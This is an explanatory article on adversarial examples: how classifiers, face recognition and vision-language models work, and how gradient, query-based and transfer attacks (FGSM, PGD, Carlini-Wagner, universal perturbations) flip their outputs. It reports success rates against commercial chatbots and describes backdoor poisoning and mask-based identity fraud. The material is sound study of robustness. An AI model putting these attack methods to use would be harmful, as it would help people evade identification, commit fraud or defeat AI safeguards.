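# Adversarial examples and the reliability of automated object and person recognition

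## What recognition systems compute and what an adversarial example is

Automated image recognition is the use of software to identify what a picture shows, such as an animal, a road sign or a particular person. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, airports to check travellers against passport photographs, and police forces to search photograph collections for a suspect. Almost all current systems rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure has tuned on example pictures. Deliberately altering a picture can often make these networks give a wrong answer, sometimes even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade.

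### Classifiers and detectors

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Programs usually divide these by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image classifier takes all these values and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The usual list for ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, including ostrich. The last step of the network normally turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number is the answer. That number is safer to read as a comparison with the other classes on the list than as the probability that the answer is right, because a picture of something that is not on the list still gets one of the listed names.

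*A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes the arithmetic of a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The units are arranged in successive layers. Training uses pictures with known correct labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for the pixels instead of the weights, and most attack methods start with it.

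A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, which is of little use for a street scene. A detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.91" around a pedestrian. The operator chooses a cut-off and the software drops every box that scores below it, so a pedestrian whose boxes all score too low is missing from the output. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because they consider many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and an attacker who wants to hide an object has to defeat every box that might detect it.

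### Face recognition

Nobody can train a classifier with one class for every person who might walk past a camera, so face recognition systems compare pictures instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes three steps: find the face, extract its features, and compare them with those of another face. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) adds a fourth, alignment, between the first two. Alignment turns and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. It raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

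A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should lie close to the lists from other photographs of the same person. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) and many vendors call this a template. A short piece of code compares two embeddings and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system reports that the photographs show the same person.

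Each algorithm has its own scale, so neither a score nor a threshold can be interpreted without knowing which algorithm it belongs to. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because two different people would score that high in fewer than 5 of every 10 million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm gave the pair 2521, which is weak evidence of a match because nearly half of all pairs of strangers would score as high. The owner of the system chooses the threshold as a matter of policy. Raising it rejects more genuine users, and lowering it accepts more strangers.

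One-to-one checking, or verification, compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a bank compares a selfie with an identity card. One-to-many search, or identification, compares a face with everyone in a database, so the same error rate per comparison can produce far more false matches. Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face unlocks a phone with Face ID at about one in a million. At that rate per comparison, a search of 12 million strangers would produce about 12 false matches.

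The results of a search also depend on two settings, the number of top matches to return and the minimum score a match needs, which the UK's National Physical Laboratory describes in its test of a search algorithm from Idemia (NPL 2025). Grother separates a "lights out" search, in which the software's result is taken as the conclusion, from an investigation, in which a person reviews a ranked list of candidates. In an investigation, the system's owner may set the minimum score to zero. The search then always returns somebody, even when the person in the picture is not in the database, and the top candidate is only the closest match found.

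Software that counts faces in a crowd or estimates someone's age does part of this work without identifying anyone. The Congressional Research Service found that laws, agencies and vendors often call all of it "facial recognition," so a claim about facial recognition may concern a system that never compares two people.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, answers in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes or applying a match threshold. One part of it turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model takes these together with the user's words and produces an answer a few letters or a word at a time. The answer to "what is this?" may be a sentence that names the bird, the tree behind it and the likely country. Errors are harder to count because the bird may be right and the country wrong, and the sentence usually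 comes without a score. An attacker can alter the text as well as the picture. NIST found the research divided on whether combining image and text makes a model harder to fool. Some papers report that it does, while others describe successful attacks on both at once.

### The definition and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and gave it a mathematical form. Let *x* be the original picture, as a list of *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, and let *f* be the classifier, so that *f(x)* is the label it gives. The perturbation *r* is a list of the same length, with one change for each value. The attacker picks a wrong label *l* and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

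$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Size here means ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps all values between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a picture.

Most later work turns the question round. It fixes the largest permitted change, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and asks whether any perturbation inside the budget makes the answer differ from the correct label *y*:

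$$\lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+r) \ne y$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Researchers mostly use a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the same budgets to compare 186 defended models. Suppose an orange pixel has red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 40. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48, which changes the shade only faintly. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by this much and choose the direction of each change separately.

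Some tests limit the straight-line distance instead. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of a little over 2 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. Bunzel therefore treats it as the weaker threat, and models do score better under it. A robustness figure is nearly useless unless the limit used in the test is also given.

Adversarial perturbations cause errors because of their direction, and random noise is much less effective. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits. For one small network, crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice the size, caused no errors. Even with noise so heavy that people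 could hardly read the digits, half the answers were still right. On photographs, the crafted changes were even smaller. The team made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

The budget is a rough substitute for the requirement that a person would still give the original answer, which a formula cannot check. A sticker on a road sign exceeds a budget of 8/255 and is plainly visible, yet drivers still read the sign correctly and a classifier may not. Signs altered this way also count as adversarial examples.

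### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong answer, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer and is therefore easier. Older literature can use "targeted" differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses it for attacks on a particular user or set of inputs, and uses "specific" and "generic" errors for the distinction made here.

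In face recognition, an impersonator needs a high similarity score with one particular person. Someone evading a search needs a low score with their own earlier photographs and does not care who else they resemble. Impersonation therefore mainly threatens one-to-one checks, and evasion mainly threatens searches.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's structure and weights. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST recommends assuming it in tests because it gives the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and can at most submit pictures and read the results. Many cases fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the type of network but not its weights. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking an animal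 classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels and was trained on pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures and train a surrogate model to practise on.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when every image is attacked within a stated budget. The standard leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 1,830 of the 10,000 test images. This robustness took years of work on defences. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried on ordinary networks.

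Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack can only lower it. Researchers overestimated robust accuracy so often that they needed a common test. One such test, AutoAttack, lowered almost all the published figures in a large re-evaluation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. For the model above, it would be about 20%, counting only the pictures the model first got right. A targeted attack on the same model would have a lower rate, because most wrong answers would not count as successes.

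### Masks, tampered training data and plain mistakes

News reports often describe four different things as fooling a recognition system. One is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input of a trained model. The attacker usually calculates this change from the model itself or from a surrogate model.

In a presentation attack, somebody holds up a printed photo to the camera, plays a video on a phone or wears a mask. The matching software may work as intended, because the mask does look like the victim. The Center for Identification Technology Research (CITeR, 2025) splits a face check into two questions: whether the sample matches the stored reference, and whether it comes from a live person. A good mask can pass the first test, so the system has to catch it with the second. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second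 half of 2020, in which people seeking unemployment benefits used masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. NIST classifies these attacks as evasion, along with calculated perturbations, although wearing a wig requires no knowledge of gradients.

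Poisoning, or tampering with training data, happens before the model is finished. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and gave those pictures a false label. The trained network then gave the false label to any picture with the patch. Other researchers have planted the same kind of backdoor in face systems, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. When the system is in use, such a trigger looks much like an adversarial sticker, but a model trained on clean data would ignore it.

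Ordinary errors happen without an attacker, so NIST leaves them out of its catalogue. Grother's list of what still defeats good face algorithms in 2026 includes very poor images, many years of ageing, children's faces and injuries. Identical twins remain a problem, and a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger. An error rate measured on ordinary pictures predicts errors of this kind, but it predicts very little about how the model will perform against an attacker, who searches for the rare pictures on which it fails.

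Some cases do not fit into one category. Eyeglass frames printed with a pattern calculated to mislead a face recognition system are both a perturbation and a presentation attack. In a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples on which the software was uncertain and found 100 that somebody had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating a perturbation. Trusov and colleagues propose dropping the word "attack", arguing that the perturbations do not fool people and that a network that is fooled must have learned its task badly. They may well be right about the cause, but anyone who relies on the output still needs to know whether somebody intended the error, because a person who did will try again.

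### Origins in spam filtering

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters that added up a weight for each word. Lowd and Meek studied such filters soon afterwards. A few well-chosen changes could get a message past the filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelt words typical of spam and added words common in ordinary mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images. Before 2004, Matsumoto and colleagues had already misled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material, and NIST traces the theory back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

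In 2013 Szegedy's group and a group around Biggio independently used gradients to compute such changes. Biggio's group worked on simpler models, while Szegedy's showed that changes people could hardly see had the same effect on deep networks, which had just become the best image recognisers. Interest in the subject then grew rapidly, and many papers have since treated this as the field's beginning. Biggio and Roli object that much of the work on deep networks rediscovered what research on spam and malware had already established.

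## How an attacker computes a small change that flips the answer

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can find adversarial examples with the same mathematics used to train it. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture's pixels to raise it. In both cases, the software computes a gradient by running the picture forwards through the layers to get the loss, then working backwards layer by layer, a procedure called backpropagation. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, one pass forwards and one back give the attacker a gradient of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value.

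### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier shows why this is enough. Suppose a program tells cats from dogs with a single weighted sum of the 150,528 values, and a positive score means "cat". Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a certain photograph scores +2. The budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by the full budget and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by less than two hundred-thousandths, but all of them move it down. The total shift is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights:

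$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.36$$

The score falls from 2 to about −0.36, so the answer becomes "dog". No perturbation within the budget could lower the score further, because the change to each value already lowers it as much as possible. This calculation ignores values too close to black or white to change by the full amount. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

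Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, the worst-case shift is *εmn* for a picture with *n* values and weights of average size *m*. The shift therefore grows with the number of values even though the budget stays the same. With weights of the same size, a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values would allow a shift of only about 0.05. The team also tried the attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% of them after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel. The perturbation did not look to a person as if it had anything to do with 3s or 7s.

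A deep network is not a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one over short distances, partly because engineers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. Close to the original picture, the loss then follows a straight-line approximation:

$$L(\theta, x+r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + r \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

*θ* stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and *r* for the perturbation. The last term multiplies each change by the matching entry in the gradient and adds up the results. This sum uses the gradient the way the cat-and-dog example used the weights.

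### The fast gradient sign method

If the approximation holds, the best perturbation within a budget takes one line to write down:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by exactly *ε*. The size does not matter because the budget limits each value separately, so even a value with little influence can change by the full *ε*. The software then keeps the results between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label instead and subtracts the step, which moves the picture towards that label.

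Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of 2014, with a photograph of a panda. They used an *ε* of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". The example became the field's best-known illustration, and reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint it.

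The panda is a single picture, and the evidence that the method works widely came from smaller images. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, another network got 87.15% wrong. Both budgets are much larger than 8/255, which is about 0.03, but neither compares directly with it. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the first on the ground that digit images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after the change. The second applies to pixel values that the team had rescaled. The stronger digit network gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score is no sign that a picture is unaltered.

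The method needs only one gradient per picture, so it is mainly used to produce adversarial examples by the million, for instance as training data. It was not designed to find the smallest perturbation. An attacker can reduce *ε* afterwards until the label is about to flip back, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this only searches along the line set by the first gradient, so a smaller perturbation may exist elsewhere.

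A single large step also relies on the straight-line approximation across the whole budget, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the effect on Inception v3, a later Google classifier, with all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The fast method halved accuracy at 2/255, the smallest budget they tried, and raising the budget to 32/255 made almost no further difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128/255, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either.

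### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and compute a fresh gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues moved every value by 1/255 per step and cut back any value that strayed outside the budget. They set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the general version, projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

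$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is *α*, and Π is the projection, which replaces any picture outside the permitted region with the nearest picture inside it. When the budget limits each colour value, the projection adjusts each value separately. If a red value may not exceed 208 and a step of 2 would raise it from 207 to 209, the projection sets it to 208. When the budget limits the straight-line distance instead, the projection shrinks any perturbation that is too long to the maximum length.

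Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point inside the permitted region, because the loss has many separate peaks there and a search that always starts in the same place may climb a low one. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height, with no extreme outliers. The team therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist that such methods rarely find.

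Researchers use PGD to estimate robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change them within a stated budget. PGD does not try to make the perturbation smaller than the budget allows. AutoAttack includes an improved version of it.

### The smallest change that works

The opposite question is how little change would be enough. For the cat-and-dog program, the answer is a budget of 2/150.528, or about 3.4/255, which brings the score exactly to zero. A deep network needs a search. Szegedy and colleagues made the first such search on deep networks in 2013, before the fast method existed. The condition that the network must output a particular wrong label *l* is hard for an optimisation program to handle, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised a sum:

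$$c\,\lVert r \rVert + L(\theta, x+r, l)$$

The constant *c* weights the size of the perturbation relative to the loss for the wrong label. The attacker repeats the search with different values of *c* until finding a suitable one.

Besides making AlexNet label altered pictures as ostriches, the researchers attacked a network of about a billion weights that had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. They had trained a car detector on top of this network, and it no longer recognized cars in slightly altered pictures. Their experiments with digits fit the arithmetic of the weighted sum. They trained three linear classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. Making a classifier get every digit wrong took an average change per pixel of 0.062 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.14 for the third. Smaller weights therefore gave some protection, but the third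 classifier got about a fifth of the unaltered digits wrong.

Trusov and colleagues recently reran the 2013 method on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The network had labelled one photograph "goldfish" with 65.6% confidence and another "American chameleon" with 25.3%. After 100 steps of the method, it labelled both "Siamese cat" with 99.9% confidence. The changes were hard to see at first, but an expert could recognise the faint patterned noise in the smooth background as tampering.

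Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, improved the search by changing the penalty. Their formula for the straight-line distance is:

$$\min_r \; \lVert r \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+r), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq l} Z_i(x') - Z_l(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

*Z* is the raw class scores, before the network's last step converts them to numbers that add up to 1. The difference inside *g* is the strongest other class's lead over the target *l*. With *κ* set to zero, *g* is positive while any other class is ahead and zero once the target catches up, so from then on the search only makes the perturbation smaller. A larger *κ* makes the search continue until the target leads by that margin, which helps when the picture also has to mislead other models.

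The raw scores matter because the ordinary loss hardly changes at the start, when the network is nearly certain and a small change to the picture barely moves its final probabilities. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth around the original pictures and about one half near the closest adversarial examples. No single value of *c* can balance the size of the change against the loss across such a range. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, and the ordinary loss, which earlier work had mostly used, did worst.

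One proposed defence, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely by making networks so certain of their answers that the gradients rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every picture they tried, which showed that the defended networks were still vulnerable and that the earlier attacks had failed to find the weakness.

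For each picture, the search for *c* takes 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps, against one step for the fast method, but no attack took more than a few minutes per picture. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced every target label they tried for 1,000 photographs, with an average straight-line distance of 0.32 for the easiest label. The average was 0.91 for DeepFool, a quicker method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary between two labels. Another version of Carlini and Wagner's attack counts altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes. It altered about 48 of a photograph's 89,401 pixels to produce the easiest wrong label and about 5,200 to produce the least likely one. Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and made a digit classifier report each of the ten digits in turn, though none of the ten results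 looked like a digit to a person.

This formulation measures how close a picture is to being misclassified. If it finds an adversarial example, the safe distance is no larger than the distance to that example, though a better search might find a closer one.

### One change for many images

The attacks so far need a new calculation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation *v* that changes the label of most pictures when added to them:

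$$\lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+v) \ne f(x) \;\text{ for at least a share } 1-\delta \text{ of pictures } x$$

The limit *ξ* caps the size of *v*, the change added to every picture. The procedure starts with *v* at zero and goes through a collection of pictures one by one. Whenever adding *v* doesn't change a picture's label, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would push that picture over a boundary, adds it to *v*, and projects *v* back inside the limit. It goes through the collection again until *v* changes the labels of the desired share of the pictures.

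The team built perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures with a limit of 10/255, then added them to 50,000 pictures not used in the calculation. The label changed for 93.7% of these pictures on VGG-F, a small network, and for 84.0% on ResNet-152, the most modern of the six networks. The lowest figure was 77.8%, on VGG-19. A perturbation built from only 500 pictures, one for every two classes on the ImageNet list, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

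An attacker can add a finished universal perturbation to a picture with simple arithmetic, without gradients or a copy of the network, but cannot choose the wrong answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the altered pictures tended to receive a few dominant labels, which were not specified in advance. They suspect that these labels occupy unusually large regions of the space of possible pictures. A defender would also have more than one perturbation to block, because computing the perturbation from the same pictures in a different order produced clearly different ones. When the team trained VGG-F further on pictures altered with ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of labels.

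Their figures count changed labels rather than errors, so a photograph that the network labelled wrongly from the start also counts if its label changes, even to the right one.

### Reading a success rate

Published attack success rates are often impossible to compare. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) attributes this to tests on different models, incompatible definitions of success and unequal amounts of computing. The size of the allowed change alone can turn a weak result into a strong one. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to their internals. The average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, but rose to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

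An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then tell what the picture showed. A robustness figure is meaningless at a budget that large. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The paper had tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which was evidently too weak to find the errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every picture, as a routine check. If the attack never does, it is broken, and its results at small budgets can't be trusted either.

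The number of steps matters in a similar way. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attacks, always with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under the fast method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Among the pictures the network got right before the attack, the attacker's success rate rose from roughly 36% to 48%, although the network had not changed. Restarts have the same effect. On their digit network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one random start and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore plots results against the number of steps as well as the budget. If the accuracy curve is still falling at the last step, the attacker stopped too early.

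The goal can matter even more than either. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly, using attacks that keep the largest change to any colour value small. Each attack could use as large a change as it needed. The numbers in brackets are the average change on the 0-to-1 scale, where 0.004 is one step out of 255.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random wrong label | Least likely label |
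|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

All three methods look perfect when any error counts, but the fast method nearly always fails when the attacker wants a particular answer. The first column also makes the attacks look stronger than they are. ImageNet has many similar categories, and Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore aimed at the label the network considered least likely, which forces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. The fast method's 100% also depends on choosing a separate budget for each photograph. At a fixed budget of 2/255, the same method only halved the accuracy of the same network.

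Success in a targeted attack can mean that the model gives the attacker's chosen label or that it gives any wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that more than 99% of pictures pushed step by step towards the least likely label were misclassified, including those given a different wrong label. Even for the same attack, the result also depends on which pictures are counted. If a model labels 80 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly and 40 correctly under attack, its error rate under attack is 60%. But the attacker caused only 40 of those 60 errors, a success rate of 50% on the 80 pictures that the model originally labelled correctly.

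## How an image fools models its maker has never seen inside

An attacker needs a copy of a network to compute its gradient, but companies keep the weights of their commercial chatbots and recognition services private. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient from a large number of the network's answers, or compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, the tendency of such an example to fool other models too.

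### Working from the target's answers

Some services return a score with each label, such as "cat, 0.83". The attacker can raise one colour value slightly and submit the picture, then lower the same value and submit it again. The difference between the two scores gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

*L* is the loss, which the attacker works out from the returned score. The step *h* is small, and *e<sub>i</sub>* changes only the *i*-th colour value. Estimating one gradient for a photograph with 150,528 colour values therefore takes 301,056 queries, two for each value.

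Attackers can reduce the number of queries by testing many pixel values at once. They change the whole picture according to a random pattern, measure how much the score changes, and repeat this with other patterns. The average of the patterns, each weighted by the change in score it caused, points roughly along the gradient. With 50 patterns, a step takes 100 queries. The estimate is crude, but a step only has to raise the loss. Square Attack, a method from 2020, doesn't estimate a gradient. It alters a random square of the picture and keeps the alteration only if the score moves the right way.

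Attacks of this kind are called score-based. Decision-based attacks need only the label. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack among them. An attacker who wants a cat picture that the service labels "dog" starts from a photograph of a dog and blends it towards the cat picture until the label flips. Repeated halving locates the flip to within a thousandth of the distance in ten queries. The attacker then adds small random changes to the image at that point and notes which ones keep the label "dog". Their average shows which way the boundary between the labels faces, so the attacker can step back into the region labelled "dog" and blend towards the cat again. Each round brings the picture closer to the cat. A label reveals much less than a score, so these attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones.

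A chatbot returns a sentence, usually without a score. The attacker can create a score by using another model to measure how closely the sentence matches the desired description, but this is a weak guide. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested a version of AttackVLM, an older method, that uses the target's answers this way. The version succeeded on 3% of picture pairs with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

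Their own method, VISTA, uses the answers for the easier job of finding which parts of the original picture most affect the chatbot's description. It covers parts of the picture and asks the chatbot to describe what remains. Surrogate models then supply the gradients, and the attack concentrates the perturbation on the parts that mattered most. This took 121 queries per picture and succeeded on 97% of pairs with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini and 70% with Claude. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried putting the same questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model that anyone can run, instead of the target. The rates were still 93%, 81% and 64%, so the target's own answers added only 4 to 6 percentage points. Querying the target also costs money and leaves a record with the company, which might notice hundreds of nearly identical pictures from one account.

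### Practising on surrogate models

The cat-and-dog program shows why an attack on one model can work on another. An attacker who knew its weights could lower its score of 2 by 2.36 with a budget of 4/255. Now suppose the attacker can't see this program but has trained a similar one, and that a share *p* of the weights have the same sign in both. The attacker moves every colour value against the surrogate's weight. The target's score falls wherever the signs agree and rises wherever they differ, so the net shift is:

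$$\varepsilon\,(2p-1)\sum_i |w_i|$$

If half the signs match, as they would by chance, the shift is zero. For the target's score to fall from 2 to zero, about 92% of the signs must match at a budget of 4/255, 71% at 8/255 and 61% at 16/255. A larger budget makes up for a poorer surrogate, which helps explain why transfer tests on chatbots mostly use 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the attack transfers to the extent that the two gradients point the same way.

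Part of a surrogate's gradient is specific to that surrogate, and an attack of several hundred steps will exploit that part too. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, ran into this problem when they trained a small network, SPARK, to produce perturbations directly. A version with four times as many parameters did better on the surrogates, with both training pictures and new ones, but its success rate on models it had not seen was 50.8%, compared with 53.4% for the smaller version.

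Using several surrogates reduces the problem, because the parts peculiar to each model differ and partly cancel out, while the shared part adds up. Nie and colleagues tested their own attack, O-Attack, on six commercial chatbots. It succeeded 82.2% of the time with four surrogates, 81.4% with three, and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two, depending on which were used. Most of the benefit came from the first three surrogates in this test, where all the surrogates belonged to the same family.

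Random changes to the picture during the attack help for a similar reason. Before computing each gradient, the software crops and resizes the picture at random, which weeds out perturbations that work only at one exact position or scale. This also prepares the picture for the resizing and other processing that a commercial service applies before its model sees the image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varies the light instead. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a vision-language model.) At every step, its attack makes five copies of the picture, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original, tints each copy at random, and averages the gradients. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, going from three random crops per step to ten raised the success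 rate from 71.7% to 81.4% and the time per picture from about 86 to 245 seconds on one high-end graphics card for home computers.

### Aiming at an embedding

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker cannot simply raise the score of a wrong label. The attack aims at the embedding instead. The usual surrogates are the image encoders of CLIP, a family of public models that learned from captioned pictures to place a picture and its caption close together. The attacker picks a target picture *t*, for example a person asleep in bed with cats, and looks for a perturbation that moves the embedding of the original picture towards that of the target:

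$$\max_{r} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\big(E_j(x+r),\, E_j(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

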